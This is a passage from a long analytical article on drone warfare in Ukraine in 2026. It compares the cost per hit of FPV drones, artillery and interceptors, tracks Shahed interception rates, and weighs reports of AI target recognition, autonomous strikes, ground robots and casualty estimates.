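| Hornet, if it met strong air defences | $10,000–11,000 | 7–10% | $100,000–165,000 |
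| Ukrainian long-range drones at well-defended sites | $20,000–80,000 | 7–10% | $200,000–1.2 million |

The Hornet's cost per target hit is probably nearer the lower range, because it mainly attacks vehicles on roads, and Russia can't put air defences beside every lorry. Glavcom adds that the equipment it destroys costs many times more than the drone. At a 20% success rate, a target would have to cost five times as much as the drone to break even. But the price of a lorry understates what its fuel or ammunition is worth to the unit waiting for it.

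These rates change over time. Ukraine's FP-1, a long-range attack drone, surprised Russian air defences when it appeared in late 2024. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long, steep decline in the drone's success rate after that, with signs of recovery by mid-2026. If the factory price stays the same, halving a drone's success rate doubles its cost per hit.

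### Mortars, artillery and more expensive drones

Jajcay found that most of his team's sorties went to targets that another weapon had already hit, usually a mortar or a reusable drone that drops small bombs. Fewer than 10% of missions achieved a precise strike that no other weapon could have made. If the share was 5%, each of those strikes cost $10,000.

A mortar shell costs less than $100, and a good crew can hit a target within five minutes of a request, whereas Jajcay's drone team needed about 15. Mortars also work in darkness and fog and under jamming. A mortar crew could fire at least 11 shells for the price of one FPV hit, so the mortar is cheaper per hit if it needs fewer than 11, as it often might against soldiers in a known position. But Jajcay concedes elsewhere that mortars have trouble hitting moving vehicles and people inside bunkers. Russia's motorcycle attacks present more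 moving vehicles, which are among the targets FPV drones suit best.

His record also reflects how commanders chose to use the drones. They had FPV drones on hand and weren't paying for them, so they used them even where a cheaper weapon would do. Another unit might have used the same equipment more effectively.

Heavy artillery shells cost much more than mortar shells. If a heavy shell cost, say, $3,000, each target hit would cost more than it did for Jajcay's team, even if the gun never missed. Artillery can still be cheaper per hit against the massed infantry that Bronk had in mind, since a single shell may hit several people.

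For the few precise strikes that troops really need, Jajcay would rather buy better drones such as the Switchblade, an American loitering munition. The Small Wars Journal article compares FPV drones with loitering munitions by modelling a brigade that has to disable 450 armoured vehicles. The model multiplies the author's estimates of the chance of success at each stage of an attack. In this model, against a strong opponent, a €1,000 FPV drone disables its target 19% of the time and a €35,000 loitering munition 47% of the time. Disabling one vehicle therefore costs about €5,300 with FPV drones and €74,000 with loitering munitions.

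A planner who allowed for a bad campaign would need about 3,200 FPV drones, for €3.2 million, or about 1,020 loitering munitions, for €35.8 million. These figures are based on the author's own estimates, which would have to be very wrong for the loitering munition to be cheaper. Its advantage is that the brigade would have to transport and launch only a third as many weapons, with fewer skilled pilots. Ukraine can resupply its crews by road, but for a battalion of US Marines on a remote island, the extra 2,200 drones might be a bigger problem than the extra €32 million.

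### Schmidt's 97% example

The same kind of calculation applies to Schmidt's hypothetical defence of the Strait of Hormuz, which stops 97% of Iran's drones and missiles. If each one has a 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of N gets through is 1 − 0.97^N, which is about 50% for 23 drones and 95% for 100.

Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"*, an article on Ukraine's interceptor industry, puts the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000. Against a defence that stops 97% of drones, an attacker would need an average of 33 for each one that got through, at a cost of about $670,000 to $1.7 million. The cost per hit would be higher, because some of the drones that got through would miss. But it would still be little compared with the cost of closing an oil terminal, so Schmidt is right that a 97% defence can fail at its purpose. If the defence stopped 99%, the attacker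 would need 100 drones for each one that got through, about three times as many.

The formula assumes that interceptions are independent, so one drone's fate doesn't affect the next. This assumption fails in large attacks, because a defence with the time and ammunition to engage only 50 drones will let the 51st through however accurate it is. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, said that larger Russian launches saturate the defences and raise the hit rate. If so, 1 − 0.97^N is too low for a large attack.

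Interceptions can also succeed or fail together, because all the crews face the same weather or the same new Russian tactic. Suppose a defence stops every drone on half of all nights and 94% on the other half. The average is still 97%, but the chance that at least one of 100 drones gets through on a given night falls from 95% to about 50%. On the bad nights, an average of six get through. Ukraine's results vary in this way. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* reports that the defences stopped 84% in one daytime raid at the end of September 2026, in a month when they had been stopping about 55%.

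### A thousand Shaheds a day and 600 Patriots a year

In his interview with Gardels, Schmidt compared Russia's target of 1,000 Shaheds a day with the 600 Patriot interceptors that Lockheed Martin had made in the previous year. If Russia met that target, it would make about 600 drones for every Patriot interceptor.

Russia's actual output is much lower. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in October 2026 that Russia was making about 10,000 drones a month, or 330 a day, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. That total includes reconnaissance drones and unarmed decoys made of plywood and foam. About 6,000 of the total were armed Gerans, Russia's name for the Shahed family, and 4,000 of those had jet engines. Other estimates of jet production are lower, at 2,000 a month in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*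 and 3,000 in UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. The October estimate works out to about 120 armed drones for each Patriot interceptor, or 200 drones if decoys and reconnaissance drones are included.

Ukraine stops Shaheds mostly with jammers, fighter aircraft, trucks with heavy machine guns and, increasingly, interceptor drones. Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day in early 2026, three times Russia's daily drone output in October. If Ukraine relied on Patriots instead, even a cost ratio of 120 to one would be alarming.

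The cost exchange improves just as much. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, at least 80 times as much as the Shahed it destroys. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) describes drones so cheap that a defender could use 20 of them on a $20,000 Shahed without spending more than the attacker. With Schmidt's own $15,000 Merops, the defender could use only one. Guns use cheap ammunition, and jammers use none. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, the country was stopping 95 to 100% of ordinary Shaheds by December, depending on the weather.

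Schmidt's ratio is therefore misleading about Ukraine, though it fits an army that has only expensive missiles to fire at cheap drones. The United States and its allies spent billions of dollars on missiles in three days of the war with Iran before asking Ukraine for help. Schmidt proposes using large numbers of cheap defences, which is what worked for Ukraine.

The more serious consequence of the Patriot shortage is that ballistic missiles get through, and cheap interceptor drones can't solve that problem. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track*, the deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence counted 61 ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine in April, 107 in May, 134 in June, and 198 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in July, a total of 500. NV's October figures imply that Russia builds about 1,260 of its two main ballistic types a year, two for every Patriot interceptor that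 Lockheed Martin made for all its customers.

### Interceptors, jets and the response

The advantage of cheap interceptors over Shaheds lasted only a few months. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine proved its interceptor drones in 2025 and began using them on a large scale in 2026. In March they flew nearly 55% more sorties than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in a single week that month, then sent noticeably fewer. The interceptors were probably part of the reason, but Russia was also switching its factories to a new model.

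That model had a jet engine. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. The first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*). Ukrainian intelligence estimates that the jet-powered ones fly at 400 to 500 km/h, and a Ukrainian member of parliament quoted in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* gives a top speed of 650 km/h. Machine-gun crews had much less time to fire at the faster drones, and many interceptors were too slow to catch them. In September Russia launched more than 2,730 jet-powered drones, and Ukraine stopped only about 55% of them (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

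Ukraine then quickly got better at shooting down Russia's jet Shaheds. About a third of them got through in October, according to *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026). Ukraine shot down 77% in one week in late November, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), and by 6 December its commander-in-chief put the rate at 80% or more.

Yet the number of jets that got through fell much less than these percentages suggest, because Russia was launching far more of them. About 1,200 got past the defences in the first 26 days of September, and 255 did in the November week, a rate of about 1,100 a month.

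Stopping the jet-powered Shaheds also cost more than stopping the ordinary ones. F-16 fighters bring down 40% of the jet-powered drones, according to the commander-in-chief, who also said that Ukraine was short of air-to-air missiles for the F-16s. For now, Ukraine relies heavily on the crewed fighters that Schmidt dismissed to stop the fastest drones. It was testing interceptor drones that could replace the fighters in this role, but the member of parliament thought that building them cheaply in large numbers would be harder than designing them.

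Stopping one jet can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026). The charity that made this estimate believes only interceptor drones can keep air defence affordable.

Lasers might lower the cost further, since they use electricity instead of ammunition. Katola reports that in November Ukraine showed six methods against jets within 13 days, including a laser. A presidential adviser said it was too early to discuss series production, so the laser has not yet affected the overall cost of defence.

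Russia is paying more as well. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that the jet-powered drones lack the Geran's main advantage, its low price, and that the contest is draining both countries' budgets. Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to documents that President Zelensky said Ukrainian intelligence had obtained.

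Whether the switch was worth it for Russia depends on how much more a jet costs. If Ukraine stops 80% of jets and 95% of ordinary Shaheds, Russia must launch five jets or 20 Shaheds to get one through. The jet is then the better buy if it costs less than four times as much as a Shahed, a limit of roughly $80,000 to $200,000. If Ukraine stopped 90% of jets, the limit would fall to twice the price of a Shahed. Neither side can count on a cost advantage for long, because it gives the other a strong reason to change its weapons.

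### When there are not enough drones

Cost per hit matters only if an army can buy the drones. Russia and Ukraine both depend on China for parts, and Harasym and colleagues report that a Chinese state company supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre. According to a November 2025 RUSI paper, NATO was very unlikely to match the scale of cooperation between China and Russia on small drones, and Ukraine was unlikely to have a surplus to share soon. NATO members together had ordered only tens of thousands of multirotor drones, the type that includes most FPV drones.

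Jajcay's commanders had drones to spare, but the commander who spoke to Schmidt said he had too few for his targets. For a unit short of drones, the number of hits it gets from every hundred drones matters more than the price. Jajcay's team would have got 43 hits per hundred.

Drones that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable might hit targets much more often, because the enemy can't jam them. With 10 kilometres of cable, they cost about twice as much as radio-controlled ones. If cables had saved every sortie that Jajcay's team lost to jamming and interference, its success rate would have almost doubled, from 43% to 80%, and a hit would have cost about $1,250 instead of $1,160. The real gain would be smaller, because cables snag on obstacles and make the drone harder to fly. Ukraine was also short of the cable when Jajcay wrote.

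## How far the drones work without an operator

A drone can be protected from jamming by a cable that keeps the pilot connected, or by software that lets the drone operate without the pilot for part of the attack. Schmidt's company uses software. C. J. Chivers visited arms manufacturers, test ranges and frontline units in Ukraine over 18 months and described one such attack in The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). A surveillance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone team in warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. Another pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both.

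For the third attempt, a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa used one of Schmidt's Bumblebees. Lipa and his navigator compared the drone's video with a digital map, agreed on a building, and Lipa flicked a switch that released the drone from his control. The drone lost its radio link on the way down, kept flying and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had hurt anyone.

In this attack, people found and identified the target and decided to hit it, and software flew the drone for the last stretch. But writers also use "autonomous drone" for a machine that searches a field and picks out a soldier by itself, which is a much bigger change.

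### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: search an area, detect something there, identify it, decide whether to attack, approach and strike. The table shows how people and software usually divide these steps in late 2026 on drones with some autonomy. On an ordinary FPV drone, people do nearly everything.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Navigates to an area, sometimes without satellite signals | Chooses the area and watches the video |
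| Detect | Marks possible targets in the video | Looks for targets the software missed |
| Identify | Suggests what kind of target it is | Checks that it really is an enemy target |
| Decide | On some drones, ranks the possible targets | Approves the attack |
| Approach | Follows the chosen target after lock-on | Flies the drone until lock-on |
| Strike | Completes the dive, even without a link | Can break off the attack while the link works |

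Chivers found software doing some part of almost every step of a mission, from take-off to the final dive. A company called X-Drone had trained drones to search for a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. But no publicly known drone automated a whole combat mission, and drones under full human control were far more common and caused most of the wounds.

In August 2026, terminal guidance was still the most common kind of autonomy. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a later New York Times investigation, the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target.

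Most Ukrainian drones probably lacked even terminal guidance. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian supplier, had delivered more than 50,000 terminal guidance modules by the end of 2025, a year in which Ukraine planned to make 4.5 million drones. That is about one module for every 90 drones, though the true share is higher because other firms sell similar software. An officer who brings new technology into the Khartia Brigade, Lipa's unit, compared full autonomy to the top of the Empire State Building. "We are inside the building but only on the first floor," he told Chivers.

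### Jamming and the final dive

Stronger jamming gives armies a reason to automate earlier steps of an attack, because the software must complete every step that remains when the drone loses its link to the operator. If the link fails during the final dive, the drone only has to keep following a target that a person has already approved. If it fails a few kilometres earlier, the drone must also find and identify a target, or the attack fails.

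In the first of these handovers, a pilot using NORDA's software flies the drone most of the way, places a cursor over a vehicle or building on the screen and approves the attack. The drone then steers itself towards the target. In a demonstration that Chivers watched, the drone chased a moving car for half an hour and closed in each time the pilot locked on, whatever the driver did. The pilot took back control at the last moment to avoid hitting the car.

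Chivers points out that the conditions were easy. It was daylight, the car was slow and alone, and no trees or power lines stood in the way. The software also didn't have to determine whether the car was military, because the pilot had already done that.

Schmidt's Hornet can lock on to a target from 300 to 500 metres away and then dive without a link to its operator. Even at 100 km/h, the dive would take only 11 to 18 seconds. On a 200-kilometre flight, the drone's full range, the dive covers at most 0.25 per cent of the distance. An operator who is still connected when the Hornet locks on therefore gives up very little control over what it hits.

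The Hornet is much more autonomous if it loses contact before lock-on and then selects a target itself, as The Insider describes. Neither The Insider nor Glavcom reports how often the drone has selected a target alone in combat, or how often it chose correctly.

Lock-on distances have grown, so the pilot can hand over control sooner. NORDA's rose from 400 metres to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software in combat now recognizes targets from an average of about 1 kilometre away, up from 300 metres, with 2 kilometres possible in the best conditions. At 2 kilometres, however, the pilot sees less of what the drone is about to hit.

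Kirichenko (2025), a researcher at the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, wrote that AI had raised the accuracy of Ukraine's FPV drones from 30–50% to around 80%. Jajcay's FPV team would also have reached 80% if software had saved every sortie lost to jamming and interference. But terminal guidance can't save a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target, so 80% is closer to the upper limit for a team like Jajcay's than to its likely average.

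CSIS goes further, claiming that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. This can't be true of Jajcay's team, since three times its success rate of 43% is more than 100%. It could be true of units that started with a success rate of 20 or 25%, perhaps because they faced heavier jamming or had less experienced pilots.

Technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This is consistent with the software's gains, because a good pilot may do better than the software on a clear link, but when jamming cuts the link, the software only has to do better than a drone that nobody is steering.

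### Steering through a cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids Schmidt's choice between becoming useless and finishing the attack alone when the radio link is lost. It unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and this cable carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video instead of radio. The pilot can identify the target at close range, follow it and turn the drone away at the last second. This is not possible with a drone on terminal guidance that has lost its link.

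Fibre-optic drones would greatly weaken the military argument for autonomy if they worked everywhere, but they can fly only as far as their cable reaches. The drone in Jajcay's example had 10 kilometres of cable, while the Hornet flies up to 200 kilometres. An army can therefore use cables to keep pilots connected for many attacks near the front, where most FPV drones operate, but not for attacks on supply roads far behind it. Kirichenko adds that in 2025 both armies were already working on ways to disrupt each other's fibre-optic drones.

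Pilots can also fly drones at long range over a satellite connection, as Russian crews did through Starlink until Ukraine restricted their use of it. This keeps a person in control at distances no cable can reach, but the pilot depends on whoever runs the satellites.

Each drone controlled by cable or satellite link still needs a pilot, whereas one person could in principle launch many drones that find their own way. Retired general David Petraeus, a former CIA director, expects Ukraine to use more autonomous systems by the end of 2026, which would reduce the need for drone pilots, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). Petraeus also advises a drone company, according to The New Republic. Even if engineers solved jamming, armies short of pilots would still want drones that need fewer of them.

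### Avengers and its 70%

Software must recognize military targets in video to take over the earlier steps. Ian Laffey, an American programmer whose start-up works in Ukraine, told The New Republic that this takes thousands of pictures of each kind of target, "from every angle". Ukraine has an enormous supply of such pictures because its drones film the war every day.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has turned this footage into a training set called Avengers. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes 5 million frames, most of them from the army's Delta software, in which annotators have labelled tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft such as Shaheds. The ministry used the frames to train a detection system that now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. Janes dates the announcement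 to 10 August 2026.

The system mostly helps people watch video. An earlier ministry announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, presented it as a way to help operators decide faster and make fewer mistakes when tired. For that job, 70% is useful, because a tired soldier with several screens will miss things, and loses only a few seconds if the software mistakenly marks a haystack.

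The figure is much less informative about whether a drone could attack on its own, because it leaves out false alarms. Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them enemy targets, and the software finds 70 of those targets. If it also wrongly marks 1% of the other 900 vehicles, it adds nine false alarms, and 11% of its marks are wrong. If it wrongly marks 5%, it adds 45 false alarms, and 39% of its marks are wrong. The ministry could report 70% in either case.

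The number of false alarms also depends on where the drone flies. If the same 100 targets were in a city with 10,000 other vehicles, an error rate of 1% would produce 100 false alarms, more than the 70 correct detections. Software that works well over an almost deserted front could therefore be dangerous over a city, even if its error rate stayed the same.

The 70% figure also does not show how well the system distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Tanks are easy to recognise, but a soldier without a visible weapon can look much like a farmer, and a lorry carrying shells can look much like one carrying bread. The ministry lists infantry among the targets its data cover, but it gives no error rate for civilians and no separate results for tanks and people, or for clear weather and fog. An average of 70% could combine excellent results on vehicles in the open with poor results on men under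 trees.

It is also unclear how long a trained model stays accurate. According to CSIS, software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it needs constant new data to stay accurate as the enemy changes its methods. A model that needs constant retraining must sometimes be out of date, and therefore less able to detect them. Ukraine can retrain its models quickly because daily fighting supplies new pictures, which a country at peace would not have.

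### Drones that choose their own targets

The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on Avengers. The first is terminal guidance. In the second, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That might mean a reconnaissance drone sends back a location, or an attack drone strikes without anyone's approval.

Ukraine officially does not field weapons of the second kind. UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry and its developers strictly keep a human in the loop. But a few weeks after losing his post as defence minister, Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the drone had carried out strikes in occupied Crimea but was not in mass production.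 Both accounts can be true only if testing a drone in combat doesn't count as fielding it.

An earlier test became public in June 2026 through New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a 2024 attack by ten drones in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near the town of Chasiv Yar. The drones reportedly cut their own communications, searched for targets and struck. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to a quote in Tom's Hardware.

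If this is true, drones had already carried out all six steps more than a year before Chivers wrote that no publicly known drone did. His sentence would still be correct, because the test was secret. But the evidence is weak, because Kyiv has not confirmed the test, the main witness makes drones, and nobody filmed the deaths as they happened. The task was also easier than it might seem. The drones hardly had to identify targets, because the operators had set them to destroy anything in the area.

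The best-documented case is a Russian drone of a type called Molniya, which exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers and specialists concluded from the wreckage that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that its software selected the target on the final stretch, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The developers had apparently trained the software to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching them.

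According to Meduza, the drones in this series of attacks had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the drone that killed the three people was sending no radio signals. Investigators also found code showing what kinds of target the software could recognize. The main weakness of this evidence is that all of it comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

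Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. This is true of the last step of the decision, because nobody approved the particular object to strike. But people chose the petrol station and the kind of object to look for there, so the software decided much less than if it had searched the whole city. The drone's known mistake was in flying, not in recognizing its target. Even a perfect strike on propane tanks at a petrol station could easily have killed civilians.

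This may have been more than a single experiment. Ukraine told the Times that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, the Ukrainian news site DSnews quoted a commentator known as "Flash" as saying that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya there on a mass scale. It is unclear how many of these drones chose a target themselves, or how many hit one.

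Drones that attack other drones may become autonomous sooner than drones that attack soldiers. A Shahed against the sky is easier to recognize than a soldier in a wood, and it has nobody inside to kill by mistake. Ukraine had destroyed dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems by June 2026, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a repost of a New York Times report. Interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 by then, so the AI-driven systems had probably destroyed only a few per cent as many.

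### Groups and swarms

Schmidt has predicted since 2023 that drones will attack in swarms. The drones in a swarm exchange information and divide up the work. For example, if one hits a target, the others move on to the next without a person redirecting each of them.

By this definition, the two groups that reportedly chose their own targets were probably not swarms. Kokhanovskyy's ten drones had cut their communications link. The Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia were sending no radio signals, so they could not have been coordinating by radio. Each drone probably followed its own instructions, and several could have picked the same target. Flying without radio signals protects a drone from jamming but makes cooperation much harder. The enemy can also try to jam links between drones.

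In 2025, Chivers saw several drones that software designers had connected through a shared app. The app let pilots pass control to one another or time a series of attacks closely. He called this a step towards swarms run by computers. The app made a team of pilots more effective, but people were still directing the drones.

Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. This would be closer to the swarm Schmidt imagines, in which one person approves attacks for dozens of machines. If 64 Shaheds arrived within two minutes, that person would have less than two seconds for each decision.

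## Whether soldiers leave the front

Ukraine holds its front line with far fewer soldiers than armies used to think necessary. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that frontline units often had 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres. She describes Ukraine as "replacing infantry in many cases" with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery.

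This looks like the future Schmidt predicts, but machines are only part of the reason the line is so thin. In early 2026 roughly 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers were absent without leave, and analysts estimated that the army was short 300,000 people. Livingstone sees the thin line as a deliberate strategy as well as a necessity, but the army has not decided that it can do without the missing soldiers.

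### Living in the kill zone

By October 2026, the kill zone was 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) wide on both sides of a front more than 700 miles long, according to Myre (2026) in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*. The vast majority of casualties occur there. Neither army controls the contested ground in the middle. Maurin (2026), who fought there with a volunteer platoon, writes in *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* that this strip was only one or two kilometres wide in January 2025 but was growing quickly.

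Maurin compares two positions near Pokrovsk, a few hundred metres apart. One was an open trench 80 metres long. The first eight men his platoon sent in were out of action within 24 hours, and the next four within ten minutes. The other was two holes dug under the trees, with three riflemen in each and a drone to bring ammunition and water. Those six men held out for ten days against the same Russian assault and inflicted dozens of casualties.

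This comparison covers only two positions, a very small sample, and the Russians already knew where the trench was. But the contrast fits Biddle's account of how infantry survived earlier sharp increases in firepower by hiding and spreading out. Maurin still counts the spade and the pick among an infantryman's most valuable tools.

Hiding also keeps soldiers at the front for longer. According to Charter 97, Schmidt wrote in February that Ukrainians were spending up to 40 days there without heat. By September he was describing months underground. He also reported that 80% of Ukraine's losses occur while troops move between positions. If that is right, relieving a tired soldier may be more dangerous than leaving him in place.

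Russian infantry tries to cross the zone in groups small enough to escape notice. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a squad of five that slipped past the Ukrainian line and hid in small buildings north of Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region. Groups like this can reach a village without controlling it. *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (NV, 2026) cites October figures from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Russian infiltrators temporarily seized ten settlements with a combined area of 5.86 square kilometres that month, while Ukrainian forces liberated or cleared 11 settlements covering 3.24 square kilometres.

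### Fewer deaths, or different ones

In his February column, Schmidt cited Ukrainian estimates that Russia was losing 30,000 to 35,000 soldiers a month, killed or wounded. He saw no clear point at which such losses would make Russia give up. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, put Russian casualties at 35,000 a month and recruitment at 27,000, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine's New Air-Power Paradigm*. At those rates the Russian army would shrink by 8,000 a month, or less if some of the wounded returned to duty.

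Both figures are now out of date. Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russian losses in October (Cole, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, 2026). The November total was 68,104, another record, but Ukraine's bulletins do not separate the dead from the wounded (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November*, 2026). Losses in the first 11 months of 2026 totaled 449,404, more than in any full year of the war (h.ua, *У листопаді 2026 року Росія втратила рекордні 68 104 військових*, 2026).

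A Western government also estimated November's losses at nearly 70,000 killed or seriously wounded, according to Charter 97's summary of a Bloomberg report. The summary adds that Ukrainian data from drone video confirm the estimate. But the defence ministry's video-based count of drone casualties was 32,739 in September, and it would have had to double in two months for drone casualties alone to reach that level. The Western estimate may rest partly on the General Staff's figures.

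Estimates of the number killed vary more. The Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC have confirmed 242,747 Russian deaths by name, using obituaries, relatives' posts and local news (Basmat, 2026, *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*). This is a minimum, because many deaths leave no public trace. Meduza's *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026) gives a much higher estimate that includes missing soldiers for the first time.

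President Zelensky put Ukraine's losses at about 50,000 killed and 400,000 wounded, with many more missing, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. Радіо Свобода's *Зеленський стверджує, що сили РФ втратили вбитими приблизно 700 тисяч осіб* reports two higher counts, from the BBC and a project called UALosses.

| Army | Source | Up to | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Mediazona and BBC, in Basmat | August 2026 | 242,747, confirmed by name |
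| Russian | Leaked documents, in h.ua | November 2026 | At least 470,000 |
| Russian | Zelensky, in Радіо Свобода | July 2026 | About 700,000 |
| Russian | Mediazona and Meduza | Autumn 2026 | At least 720,000, including missing |
| Ukrainian | Zelensky, in 24 Kanal | July 2026 | About 50,000, plus many missing |
| Ukrainian | UALosses, in Радіо Свобода | 2026 | Nearly 100,000, plus almost as many missing |
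| Ukrainian | BBC, in Радіо Свобода | February 2026 | 200,000 |

If most of the missing on UALosses' list are dead, its total roughly matches the BBC's and is about four times Zelensky's. A president at war has an obvious reason to give a low number, and ZN.ua, a Ukrainian news site, pointed out that his figures did not quite match his earlier ones.

Drones have not made the war less deadly for Russians. By Ukraine's count, Russia lost more soldiers in 2026 than in the years when artillery caused most of the deaths. In February Fedorov said that Russian losses in the Donetsk region had reached 156 soldiers per square kilometre, and that above 200 "further advance becomes impossible". In October Russia captured 139.85 square kilometres along the whole front, by ISW's figures, and suffered about 390 casualties for each. It lost more ground than it took that month, but it kept attacking. Drones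 have made attacks much deadlier for the attackers, and Russia's leaders have so far accepted the losses.

Ukrainian losses may have fallen. Stubb said Russia was now suffering eight casualties for every Ukrainian one, up from three in December 2025. If Russia had 35,000 casualties a month at both times, Ukraine's would have dropped from about 11,700 a month to 4,400. A study reported in The Irish Times' *Troop casualties in Ukraine war top 2 million, study finds* (2026) put Russian casualties since 2022 at 1.4 million out of more than 2 million on both sides, a ratio of at most 2.3 to one.

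A fall that large would be the best evidence that drones save the lives of the soldiers who have them. But Stubb leads a country that supports Ukraine, and his ratio is hard to check because Ukraine says little about its own monthly losses. Drones also may not explain the whole change. The ratio would have improved without them if Russia did more of the attacking, and a thinner Ukrainian line gives Russia fewer people to hit.

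### Robots on the supply route

Ground robots have reduced soldiers' exposure to danger mainly by carrying supplies. Most are low tracked vehicles that a person steers remotely. They made 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. On most missions, they carried ammunition, food and water forward or brought wounded soldiers back.

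Schmidt says most Ukrainian losses occur on these journeys, so each one a robot makes instead of a person probably matters a great deal. Zelensky said in April that robots had saved lives 22,000 times in three months, which would be true only if a soldier would have died on every trip.

A robot can also make a trip that no commander would order a person to make, because few soldiers would survive five hours in the open near the front. A single robot in one unit made 18 supply runs in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, nearly five hours per run, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

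It is less clear how much of the army's supply robots now carry. The Lowy Institute quotes a colonel who put the share at 70% in his brigade. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives roughly 80% for front-line logistics in general. But in May, when that article appeared, robots made about 450 trips a day, or one for every 2.5 kilometres of front. Even with so few soldiers to supply, this seems too low to be 80% of all deliveries, so the figure may describe the units that use robots most.

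Russia also uses ground robots for supply, and its experience suggests that the change can easily reverse. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that these losses are forcing Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. The 4,000 figure is doubtful, since the General Staff had counted only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022. But it is plausible that an army that runs out of robots has to send people again.

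### Positions without soldiers

Ukrainian soldiers have also used robots in "dozens" of assaults, according to UNITED24 Media, compared with more than 111,000 robot missions of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026. The few assaults with published details show what robots can already do alone and where people still take part.

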